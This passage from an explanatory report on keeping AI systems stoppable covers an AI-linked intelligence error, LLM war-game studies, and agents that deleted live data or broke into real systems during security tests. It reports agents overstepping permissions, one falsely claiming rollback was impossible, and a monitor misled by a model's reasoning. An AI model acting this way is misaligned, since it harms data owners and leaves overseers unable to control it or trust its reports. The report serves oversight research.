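It is not publicly known who caught the error. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits unnamed "officials" who "dug deeper into the report" just before the planned operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst, but this looks like a misreading, because in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report. None of these accounts explains why the officials looked again.

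The story rests on four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. The accounts do not describe the planes' task, so they may have been surveillance aircraft, which would probably have been watching the ship anyway. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

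The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, the source of the underlying intelligence, did not respond to CNN. Centcom did not immediately answer Agence France-Presse, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). So no official has confirmed or denied the episode in any of this coverage.

Congress reacted faster. Within days, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both this case and Minab. They also asked whether the military had kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public. Their letter relied on press reports (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026), so it does not independently confirm CNN's account. In late October, the ranking members of two House committees requested a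 closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, including the rules for keeping records of it (Wilkinson, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026).

In China, the state-run Global Times published the views of two experts but quoted no government official. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, wanted China and the United States to set up ways to keep a technical failure from becoming a security crisis. He thought they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

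### Could people have stopped the boarding?

They could, because they did. The five questions help to show how much of that was luck.

Planes can turn back, and a boarding party can stay on its own ship. The first step that nobody could fully undo would have been armed Americans boarding the Chinese ship, or the first shot if the crew resisted (question 1). Even after a peaceful boarding, the United States could have released the ship and apologized, though the diplomatic damage would have been serious.

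On question 2, no published account gives the number of hours between the report and the planned boarding. But a navy can follow a cargo ship for days while analysts check the evidence, since at 14 knots the ship covers only 336 nautical miles a day. The check that exposed the error seems to have consisted of reading the report's sources and finding out how the analyst had reached the conclusion, which might take an afternoon. There would have been a real deadline only if the ship was about to reach a port where the United States could not get at the cargo, and CNN did not report the ship's destination.

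A slower course was also available (question 3). In the summer of 1993, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks. When it docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, Saudi inspectors searched the cargo with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. The Chinese government was furious, but nobody had fired a shot. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could misjudge a Chinese ship's cargo without using chatbots, which did not become available to them until long afterward.

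The officials who examined the report in 2026 either had the authority to halt the operation or could reach someone who did (question 4). For most of the preparations, though, the people with authority did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, but it cannot explain why commanders did if they did not know a machine was involved. They seem to have trusted the report's format, which made one unchecked claim look like established intelligence, as tidy paperwork had in the case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

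Officers were under pressure to go ahead (question 5). Asking for another day risked letting parts for a nuclear weapon slip away if the report was true, and acting risked a clash with China if it was false. An officer who believed the report would have felt the first risk much more strongly.

The outcome is more reassuring if a routine review caught the error before the boarding than if one official happened to be suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives some reason to suspect luck, reporting that CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred before and that the military has no common procedure for catching them. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. If a simple rule had required every report to identify any conclusion that came from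 a chatbot, commanders would have known what to check first.

The phrase "almost started a war" also overstates the evidence. The *Yinhe* affair did not lead to fighting, and neither did the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a search in port, but the Chinese government would still have had to decide how to respond.

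### The flash war argument

People made every decision about the Chinese ship over hours or days, whereas the flash war argument is about machines that would make such decisions in seconds. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, set out the argument in his book *Army of None* (2018), drawing on the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer had made a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

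1. Two rival states let some of their drones, missile batteries or cyber tools fire back without asking a person, because each expects to lose an exchange if it waits for approval.
2. During a crisis, both states move these systems close to each other.
3. One system misreads what it detects. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a glint of sunlight that a sensor takes for the flame of a rocket.
4. It fires, the rival's system fires back, and each then responds to the other's response. Nobody has tested how the two behave together, because neither state would lend the other its software.
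5. Nobody can pause both sides. In 2010 a single exchange could halt every buyer and seller of the E-mini, but no institution has that power over two armed forces.
6. By the time the leaders find out, they have lost ships or people and must decide what to do with the forces they have left.

Automated weapons have misidentified targets before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, in two cases that Scharre discusses in detail. But the Patriots were not facing another automated system that could fire back. The later steps rest mainly on the comparison with trading programs, because there is no public record of two hostile automated forces escalating a conflict with each other.

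A small model with invented numbers shows what the exchange of fire depends on. Suppose side A fires one missile by mistake. Side B answers each incoming missile with *b* of its own, and A answers each of those with *a*. After *n* rounds A is firing

(*a* × *b*)ⁿ missiles.

If both sides answer each missile with 1.25 on average, *a* × *b* is about 1.56, and after ten rounds A is firing about 87 missiles. If both answer with 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the exchange dies out. It also dies out if A stays at 1.25 but B answers with 0.7, because the product is then 0.875. In this model, one government can end the exchange without a pause that covers both sides.

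One side can also slow the exchange down. Ten rounds at two seconds each take 20 seconds. If B's officers need five minutes to approve each reply, the same ten rounds take at least 50 minutes, provided A's systems fire only in response to attacks. But a side that answers late or with less force may take more damage than it inflicts, so it will hold back only if it thinks it can absorb the loss. In Schelling's account of 1914, the danger likewise lay in how much each government expected to suffer by moving second.

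### From a skirmish to a war

The usual reply is that states choose what to delegate. Warships have carried guns with automatic modes for decades, because a crew has no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. Captains switch these modes on when they expect an attack, and the guns fire only at things approaching the ship. A navy would have to decide separately to let its missiles strike an enemy coast automatically. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so the officials who review each weapon decide whether that approval is needed.

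An exchange of fire between machines can also stop short of war. In June 2019 Iranian forces shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. Trump prepared to strike Iran but called off the attack, by his own account ten minutes before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg described the same tendency in war games with national security professionals, who retaliated less strongly after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

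This reply works well for drones over open water, but less well if the first twenty seconds sink a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard. Leaders would still have hours to decide, but they would be under much stronger pressure to hit back. They would also need to know who had fired first, and most of the evidence would come from the same sensors and software that had started the fight. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how a machine's mistake can reach commanders looking like ordinary intelligence, so the extra hours would help only if someone used them to check the facts.

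### A game with autonomous forces

Researchers use war games to study crises because no government will stage a real one. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a war game set in a future East Asia. Human players represented China, the United States and US allies. Their forces included many autonomous systems, and the players could decide how much freedom to give them. Some gave the systems more autonomy to show resolve.

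The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. They could have kept a person in control of each response, but once they handed that control over, they could not intervene while the machines were reacting. The researchers also judged that machines would be worse than people at recognizing signals meant to calm a crisis.

The game therefore usefully illustrates how a choice becomes a technical limit within a few moves. It does not show how likely this is, because it was a single game and its designers had to assume how weapons that did not yet exist would behave. Players also risk nothing by turning autonomy up, whereas a real admiral would have to worry about hitting an airliner.

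### Language models as heads of government

Later researchers let AI models make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight in each run. Every day the model chose from a list of 27 actions, ranging from waiting and peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, starting from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

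All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. That version's output included "We have it! Let's use it" among the reasons for attacking.

The models could have stopped on any of the 14 days, since they always had the option to wait or negotiate. The experiment therefore shows what models choose, and events never move too fast for them to decide. These models are also long obsolete, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, as evidence that how a model behaves in such a game depends heavily on its training.

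Rivera's study did not compare the models with human players. Two of its authors, Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, made that comparison with other colleagues in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They asked 214 national security experts to work in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave language models the same scenario. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers varied by model and by how the researchers set the task.

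The simulated teams also talked differently from the human ones. When the researchers had a model write out a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed to a degree the paper calls "farcical harmony." Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the outcome. Real advisers disagree, and disagreement can delay a war. In July 1914 Tsar Nicholas overruled his generals and held up general mobilization for most of a day. A government that replaced a meeting of ministers with a simulated one could lose that kind of resistance without noticing.

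Both the experts and the models in this study could choose restraint. The study is better evidence about governments than a game played only by models, because it includes people who do this work. But the experts were advising on a written scenario and had no real voters, allies or deaths at sea to consider.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

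At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Full-scale nuclear attacks on a rival's homeland happened, but rarely. The models had eight ways to give ground, from a minor concession to surrender, and never used any of them. At most they reduced the level of violence for a while. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

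Two features of the design resemble 1914. Payne gave some games a fixed last turn, and GPT-5.2, which was fairly restrained in games without one, became much more aggressive as the deadline approached. He also included accidents, in which an action was more violent than the one the model had chosen. These occurred in 86 percent of the games. The rival saw only the result and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

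The models could always have stopped but would not back down in a contest where doing so risked defeat, so these games do not show technical lock-in. It is unclear how far this applies to governments. Nuclear war posed no danger to the models, their training data included a great deal of writing about strategy in which escalation is a standard move, and they may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Human leaders have had nuclear weapons for eight decades and used them only in 1945. The United States and China have said that people will keep control of the decision to use them. Payne's results are more relevant to a leader who asks a model for advice during a crisis and is told that concessions never work.

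None of these games tested the kind of failure that occurred in the Chinese ship case. There, a model supplied one false fact to people who then behaved quite reasonably, given what they believed, and the model itself made no strategic choice. A game could test this by giving human commanders a mix of true and false reports, labeling the AI-written ones for only half the players, and measuring how many errors each group caught before acting.

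### The feature that made July 1914 dangerous

The crisis of 1914 was so dangerous because the countries' plans interlocked, not just because of their speed. Russia's mobilization was reversible, but it set a deadline for a German plan that led within days to an irreversible attack.

The analogy holds only if AI creates a link of that kind. One side would make a move it could still withdraw, such as sending aircraft toward a disputed island. Under the other side's systems or plans, that move would trigger an irreversible act before the two governments could talk. It would be enough for automated weapons to have permission to attack on such a signal, or for leaders to believe, rightly or wrongly, that their forces would lose if they waited even an hour.

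The Chinese ship case does not fit the idea that automated pipelines remove the chance to stop. American preparations rested on a false report, but the ship's slow progress left time to check it, and no published account describes a Chinese plan that a boarding would have triggered. Missiles on launch-on-warning fit quite well, because an alarm starts a countdown to a step that nobody can reverse, but governments built that arrangement decades before modern AI. In the RAND game, the players created such a link themselves by giving their forces more autonomy, and Payne created the deadline in his games by fixing a last turn.

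Nobody has shown publicly that two rival states have now linked their automated forces in this way, but this is only weak reassurance because states keep such arrangements secret. In July 1914 even the German chancellor, Bethmann, apparently did not know about the planned raid on Liège. The instructions each military has given its automated systems, including a list of the foreign movements that would make them fire, would be better evidence. No government will show a rival that list, but its own civilian leaders could ask to see it before a crisis, as Bethmann could have asked Moltke what his troops would do in the first week.

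## AI agents that act on live software

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools itself. The war games had to invent the consequences of a model's decisions, but agents acting on companies' live software have real ones, and several people whose data an agent deleted have published detailed accounts. People had usually decided days or months before the deletion what the agent could reach and whether anyone could undo what it did, even though some of the deletions took only seconds, which seems to support the view that nobody can keep up.

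### From a goal to an action

An agent works in a loop.

1. A person states a goal, and the program that runs the agent adds standing rules, such as a ban on deleting files without permission.
2. The model reads the goal, the rules and the record of the work so far, and proposes a step.
3. The program checks whether that step needs a person's approval.
4. If it doesn't, or if the person approves, the program carries out the step through a tool, such as a command line or a payment system. The tool acts with the permissions of whatever account or access key the agent is using.
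5. The program adds the result to the record and the model proposes another step, until it reports that it has finished, asks a question or runs out of time, or someone stops it.

A large job can use many agents, each with its own loop, so halting one leaves the others running. On a long job, the record may outgrow what the model can read at once. The program then replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary can leave out an instruction.

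A person can approve or refuse at step 3 and can pause the agent between any two steps. Rollback, returning a system to an earlier saved state, comes after step 4, and whether it is possible depends on the system the agent has changed. A company can restore an altered file from a saved copy. It needs help from the bank or the recipient to recall a payment, and it cannot recall a published file that others have already copied. Deleting a backup is especially dangerous because it can also make the effects of earlier steps permanent.

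Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's models and estimated that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Claude made these estimates by looking at each call in isolation, so it often could not tell whether a backup existed.

### Instructions that stopped nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text. The agent could also reach the live data directly, because Replit used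 a single database for testing and real use, although SaaStr had assumed there were two.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work, but he could still undo the deletion, and he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. He still lost around 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Unlike Tsar Nicholas, who had his own reasons for calling a halt "technically impossible" in 1914, the agent had no reasons of its own, but its false report could have persuaded Lemkin to give up an option he still had.

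In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she agreed. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction disappeared.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk while she typed on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent was running on a Mac mini elsewhere, and it halted only when she ran there and shut down every process, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It is unclear whether her messages reached the model between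 steps or waited until it had finished. Yue had the knowledge and authority to stop the agent, but she could not do so from her phone. The agent also had permission to delete messages, although it needed only permission to read them to make suggestions.

### Deletions that took the backups too

The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a longer chain of mistakes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's servers. The agent ran Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages. Grigorev had left that list on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating everything again. He noticed how many new items there were and stopped the agent.

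Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates and copied the old files to his new computer. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current list with the old one, which included the live platform for his online courses. The agent then proposed using Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list, saying this would be cleaner than removing items individually. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent run the command. Like Knight Capital's engineers, he made the failure much larger while trying to repair it.

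The command removed two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev's own account includes earlier decisions. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also never fully tested his backups. The deletion happened about an hour after the work began, and he had already stopped the agent once by then. He had time to stop it again, but he did not know what was on the list.

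In April 2026 another agent took nine seconds to delete live data at Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access key from an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed live data to be deleted.

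Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway eventually recovered everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

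Crane says Railway had no way to limit what an access key could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but customers could easily miss them. The narrower keys he describes mostly restrict access by project, so a key for the live project might still have been able to delete its data.

Crane's own proposals contradict his claim that his suppliers' failures had made the loss "not only possible but inevitable." A confirmation step outside the agent's control, a key with narrower permissions or a backup stored elsewhere could each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, and none required a new invention.

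### Four security tests that reached real companies

Lemkin, Yue, Grigorev and Crane could soon see that something had gone wrong, but Anthropic took months to find out that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave them access.

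Anthropic began searching its test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. At least one of the environments had therefore been open to the internet for about six months before either company knew. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and the first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

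In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of all four incidents. The runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and the table shows how the one Anthropic studied most closely ended.

| Model | What it did outside the test | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
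| Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered a real company's user records | The company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organization's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

No person ended any of these four runs, although people had plenty of time to do so. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 of 1,881 and published the package at around action 1,400. Even if that run took only 10 hours, about seven hours would have passed between the two at a steady pace. The public repository removed the package within an hour, but outside systems had already installed it.

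The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop after it accidentally made its target unreachable and recognized that it could not finish the exercise. Its command to end the exercise failed because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic later replayed part of the research model's run with a working exit command, and the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The research model's decision to stop in the original run may have been lucky, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of Anthropic's replays of that moment.

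Other replays tested how long a written warning stays effective. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it was allowed to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before its next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. This fell to 55 percent with one turn in between and 40 percent with three. The result makes it less surprising that Lemkin's eleven warnings failed, though his agent was a different and older system.

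Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and it thought the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that everything they reached was simulated. At the end of August, TechSpot reported, it described a "failure of operational security" and said its models were not "perfectly aligned." The September assessment named the misconfiguration as the immediate cause and the models' behavior as a second failure. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

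The later explanation fits the evidence better. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had made that judgment in its written reasoning about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorized actions, so a misconfiguration cannot explain that case.

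A decision by staff also explains part of the models' behavior. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Anthropic is judging its own models and staff here, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records and to employees for a separate investigation.

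The same research is a reason to be careful with agents' explanations of their actions. Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the data, and he published its list of broken rules as a written confession. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, 75 percent of its replies were yes. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, the model replied every time that it had none. An agent's explanation may describe the damage correctly, but it depends heavily on the question and is weak evidence of what led to the action.

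### How often people check

Most users could in principle refuse each step. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop, and half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

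Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. The Decoder instead stressed that they intervened only slightly more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's reading. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly ordinary parts of working together, so the 9 percent figure does not measure how often people catch a dangerous action.

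Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure doesn't show whether users would stop a dangerous one. To test this, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and someone working on a real database might look more carefully. Still, the decline is what one would expect from the experiments on automation bias.

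People pay more attention to approval requests that cover more work and come less often. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action instead of the user. In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so both checks together would have blocked only 89.6 percent. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests do not work, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

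One of Anthropic's automatic monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it was given that reasoning and about 50 percent when it was not.

Almost all these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it to run unattended. The company also says 73 percent of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop in some way. Given how often people approve dangerous commands, that share is a poor measure of how many actions someone checks. Auto mode moves the user from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring them and intervening when needed (on the loop).

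### Can companies still switch agents off?

Some people worry that companies will soon be unable to turn agents off because too much work depends on them. Weizenbaum made a similar argument about computers in the 1970s. Adoption is spreading. According to Anthropic, the health company Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. Among business customers, auto mode users complete about 25 percent more code changes than other users.

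If auto mode causes that whole difference, going back to manual approval would reduce a team's output by a fifth, since 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. The true effect may well be smaller, because the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first. A loss of a fifth would hurt, but most companies could survive it for a week. Doing without agents altogether would reduce output further.

In practice, people have taken back control quickly. Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform and now reviews each plan and types the commands himself. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. These cases were fairly easy because Grigorev knew how to do the work himself and Anthropic was suspending tests, not a service that customers paid for. A company that has dismissed the engineers who understood its software would find it much harder to take back control.

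Dependence on agents does not explain these failures. No owner left an agent running because they could not do without it. The rental firms depended on PocketOS's database, not on the agent that deleted it. Clear evidence of dependence would be a company that knew an agent was causing harm and left it running because nobody else could do the work. Until such a case appears, dependence remains a plausible future problem.

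### The five questions

The owners often did not know which step was irreversible (question 1). Grigorev and Crane feared their data was permanently lost, and Lemkin's agent told him his was. All three recovered their data from copies or features they did not know about or could not see. But nobody could undo the installation of Mythos 5's package on outside systems.

The answer to Question 2 depends heavily on when we start counting the time available to intervene. Nobody could have noticed Crane's deletion and stopped it within nine seconds. But the key with excessive permissions was already in a file before that afternoon, and anyone who checked those permissions could have replaced it. Yue needed more than three minutes mainly because she had to reach another machine. In the Mythos 5 run, seven hours would have been enough for almost any response if anyone had been watching.

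Safer arrangements existed in every case (question 3), and some were already in use nearby. Railway, for example, had built a 48-hour delay for its website but not for its programming interface. On question 4, Yue knew what was happening but had no working control, Grigorev had control but misunderstood the command, and Anthropic had the authority and the means to stop its tests but did not know it needed to.

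The incentives (question 5) were mostly small and ordinary. Grigorev saved a few dollars a month, and Anthropic's staff preferred a model that was more pleasant to use. Users who approve everything avoid dozens of interruptions a day.

In all these cases, people *had not prepared to stop*. Grigorev came closest to choosing not to stop, since he watched the agent propose the command and let it go ahead, but he thought it would delete only duplicates. Responsibility for the lack of preparation is often divided. Lemkin could not have separated Replit's databases, and Crane could not have added a delay to Railway's interface, but both could have kept a backup elsewhere.

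## Designing systems that people can stop

Most of the work of making a system stoppable happens before anything goes wrong, while there is still time for changes such as replacing Jer Crane's access key. Interruptibility is the degree to which people can halt a running system in time, safely and without unacceptable losses. Designers can improve it by lengthening the stop window, shortening the time people need to respond, or making more steps reversible so that a late stop still does some good.

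### Slowing down before an irreversible step

A hold point is a step that a process may not pass until someone releases it. Building inspectors use one before workers pour concrete over steel reinforcement, because nobody can examine the steel afterwards. The process waits by default, so an absent inspector causes a delay rather than the risk of a weak floor.

Holding an action for review takes the reviewer's time and delays everyone waiting on the result. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible, so an agent that held only those would stop about eight times in 1,000 calls. A person can read eight requests carefully, but users who face a long stream of requests approve nearly all of them.

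The weak point is knowing which steps are irreversible. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a fuller set of labels, notes the standard's own warning against relying on labels from an untrusted source. The proposal also covers disclosure, which is easy to overlook. Sending a customer list to a stranger changes no files on the computer, but it can't be undone.

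An automatic pause works even when nobody is watching. Software compares a running total, such as money spent or records deleted, with a set limit and halts the process when the total reaches it. If Summer Yue's mail service had let agents delete at most ten messages a minute, she would have lost about 30 messages in the three minutes she spent typing orders on her phone.

Automatic pauses also halt healthy processes. Suppose ordinary business crosses the limit on one day in fifty. Staff would deal with about five needless halts in 250 working days, and after a few, someone would probably raise the limit. A pause misses any fault that leaves the total being monitored unchanged. In markets, traders who see a halt coming may sell faster, as they did in China in 2016.

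Permissions usually last until somebody withdraws them, so a forgotten agent keeps its access. If an access key instead expires after an hour and only a person can renew it, the system stops within the hour when its supervisor falls ill or loses contact. A ten-hour run would need nine renewals. With such keys, Anthropic's staff would have had several chances to check the Mythos 5 run after the model made its plan and before it released the harmful package.

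Tired staff have a strong incentive to defeat this measure by writing a script that renews the key automatically. The key can also expire at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a set of accounts, so the program has to finish or reverse its current step before it loses access.

Governments can apply the same idea to exceptions. In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), waivers last at most a year, after which officials would have to argue for them again.

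### Plans, people and practice

Someone who stops a process needs to know what to do instead. The alternative may be an older version of a program, a second supplier or a slower manual procedure. Keeping it ready takes staff time even in years when nobody uses it, so it is tempting to cut, as Moltke cut the eastern deployment plan in 1913. It also goes out of date, as when a manual procedure is written for twenty clerks and fifteen of them have since left.

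The best check is to run real work through the alternative occasionally. If a company does this on 12 of its 250 working days and the alternative is half as fast, it loses about 2.4 percent of a year's output. That is a substantial loss, and a company that could halt for a day without much harm might reasonably decide not to run the check.

An institution can name one person for each hour who has the authority to stop the process, with a deputy in case of absence. This removes the search for approval, which took eight of the twelve minutes at the invented waterworks. The institution has to pay these people and accept that they will sometimes stop a healthy process. It also has to give them some information from outside the process they are judging.

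Authority alone did not help Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

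Ramos uses the episode to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions in ground combat, and he thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped him. The story supports the second point better than the first. He was the kind of person a designer would want in charge, and he still had no reason to hesitate because everything he heard was consistent. The officers who rejected the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check the warning on the screen against separate sensors, which showed nothing.

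Authority to stop a system and knowledge of its faults can also end up in different organizations. NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling or modifying an AI system in government service without prior federal approval, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). The rule has a sensible purpose, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon mid-battle would itself be a danger. But the supplier may be the first to discover a serious fault in its model. It would then need round-the-clock access to an official who could order a stop.

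Rehearsals show how long a stop takes. A team that practices halting a system measures the four times in question 2 instead of relying on a planning document. It also finds problems such as an outdated telephone number or a stop button that needs a password nobody has. Netflix went further and wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers would build services that could keep running when servers failed.

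Drills cause some disruption, and a drill that is badly separated from live systems can itself cause an accident, as when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. Drills also tend to overstate how well staff would perform in a real emergency. Stopping a simulated process takes no courage, and staff who know that a test is coming on Tuesday morning will respond faster than they would at three on Sunday.

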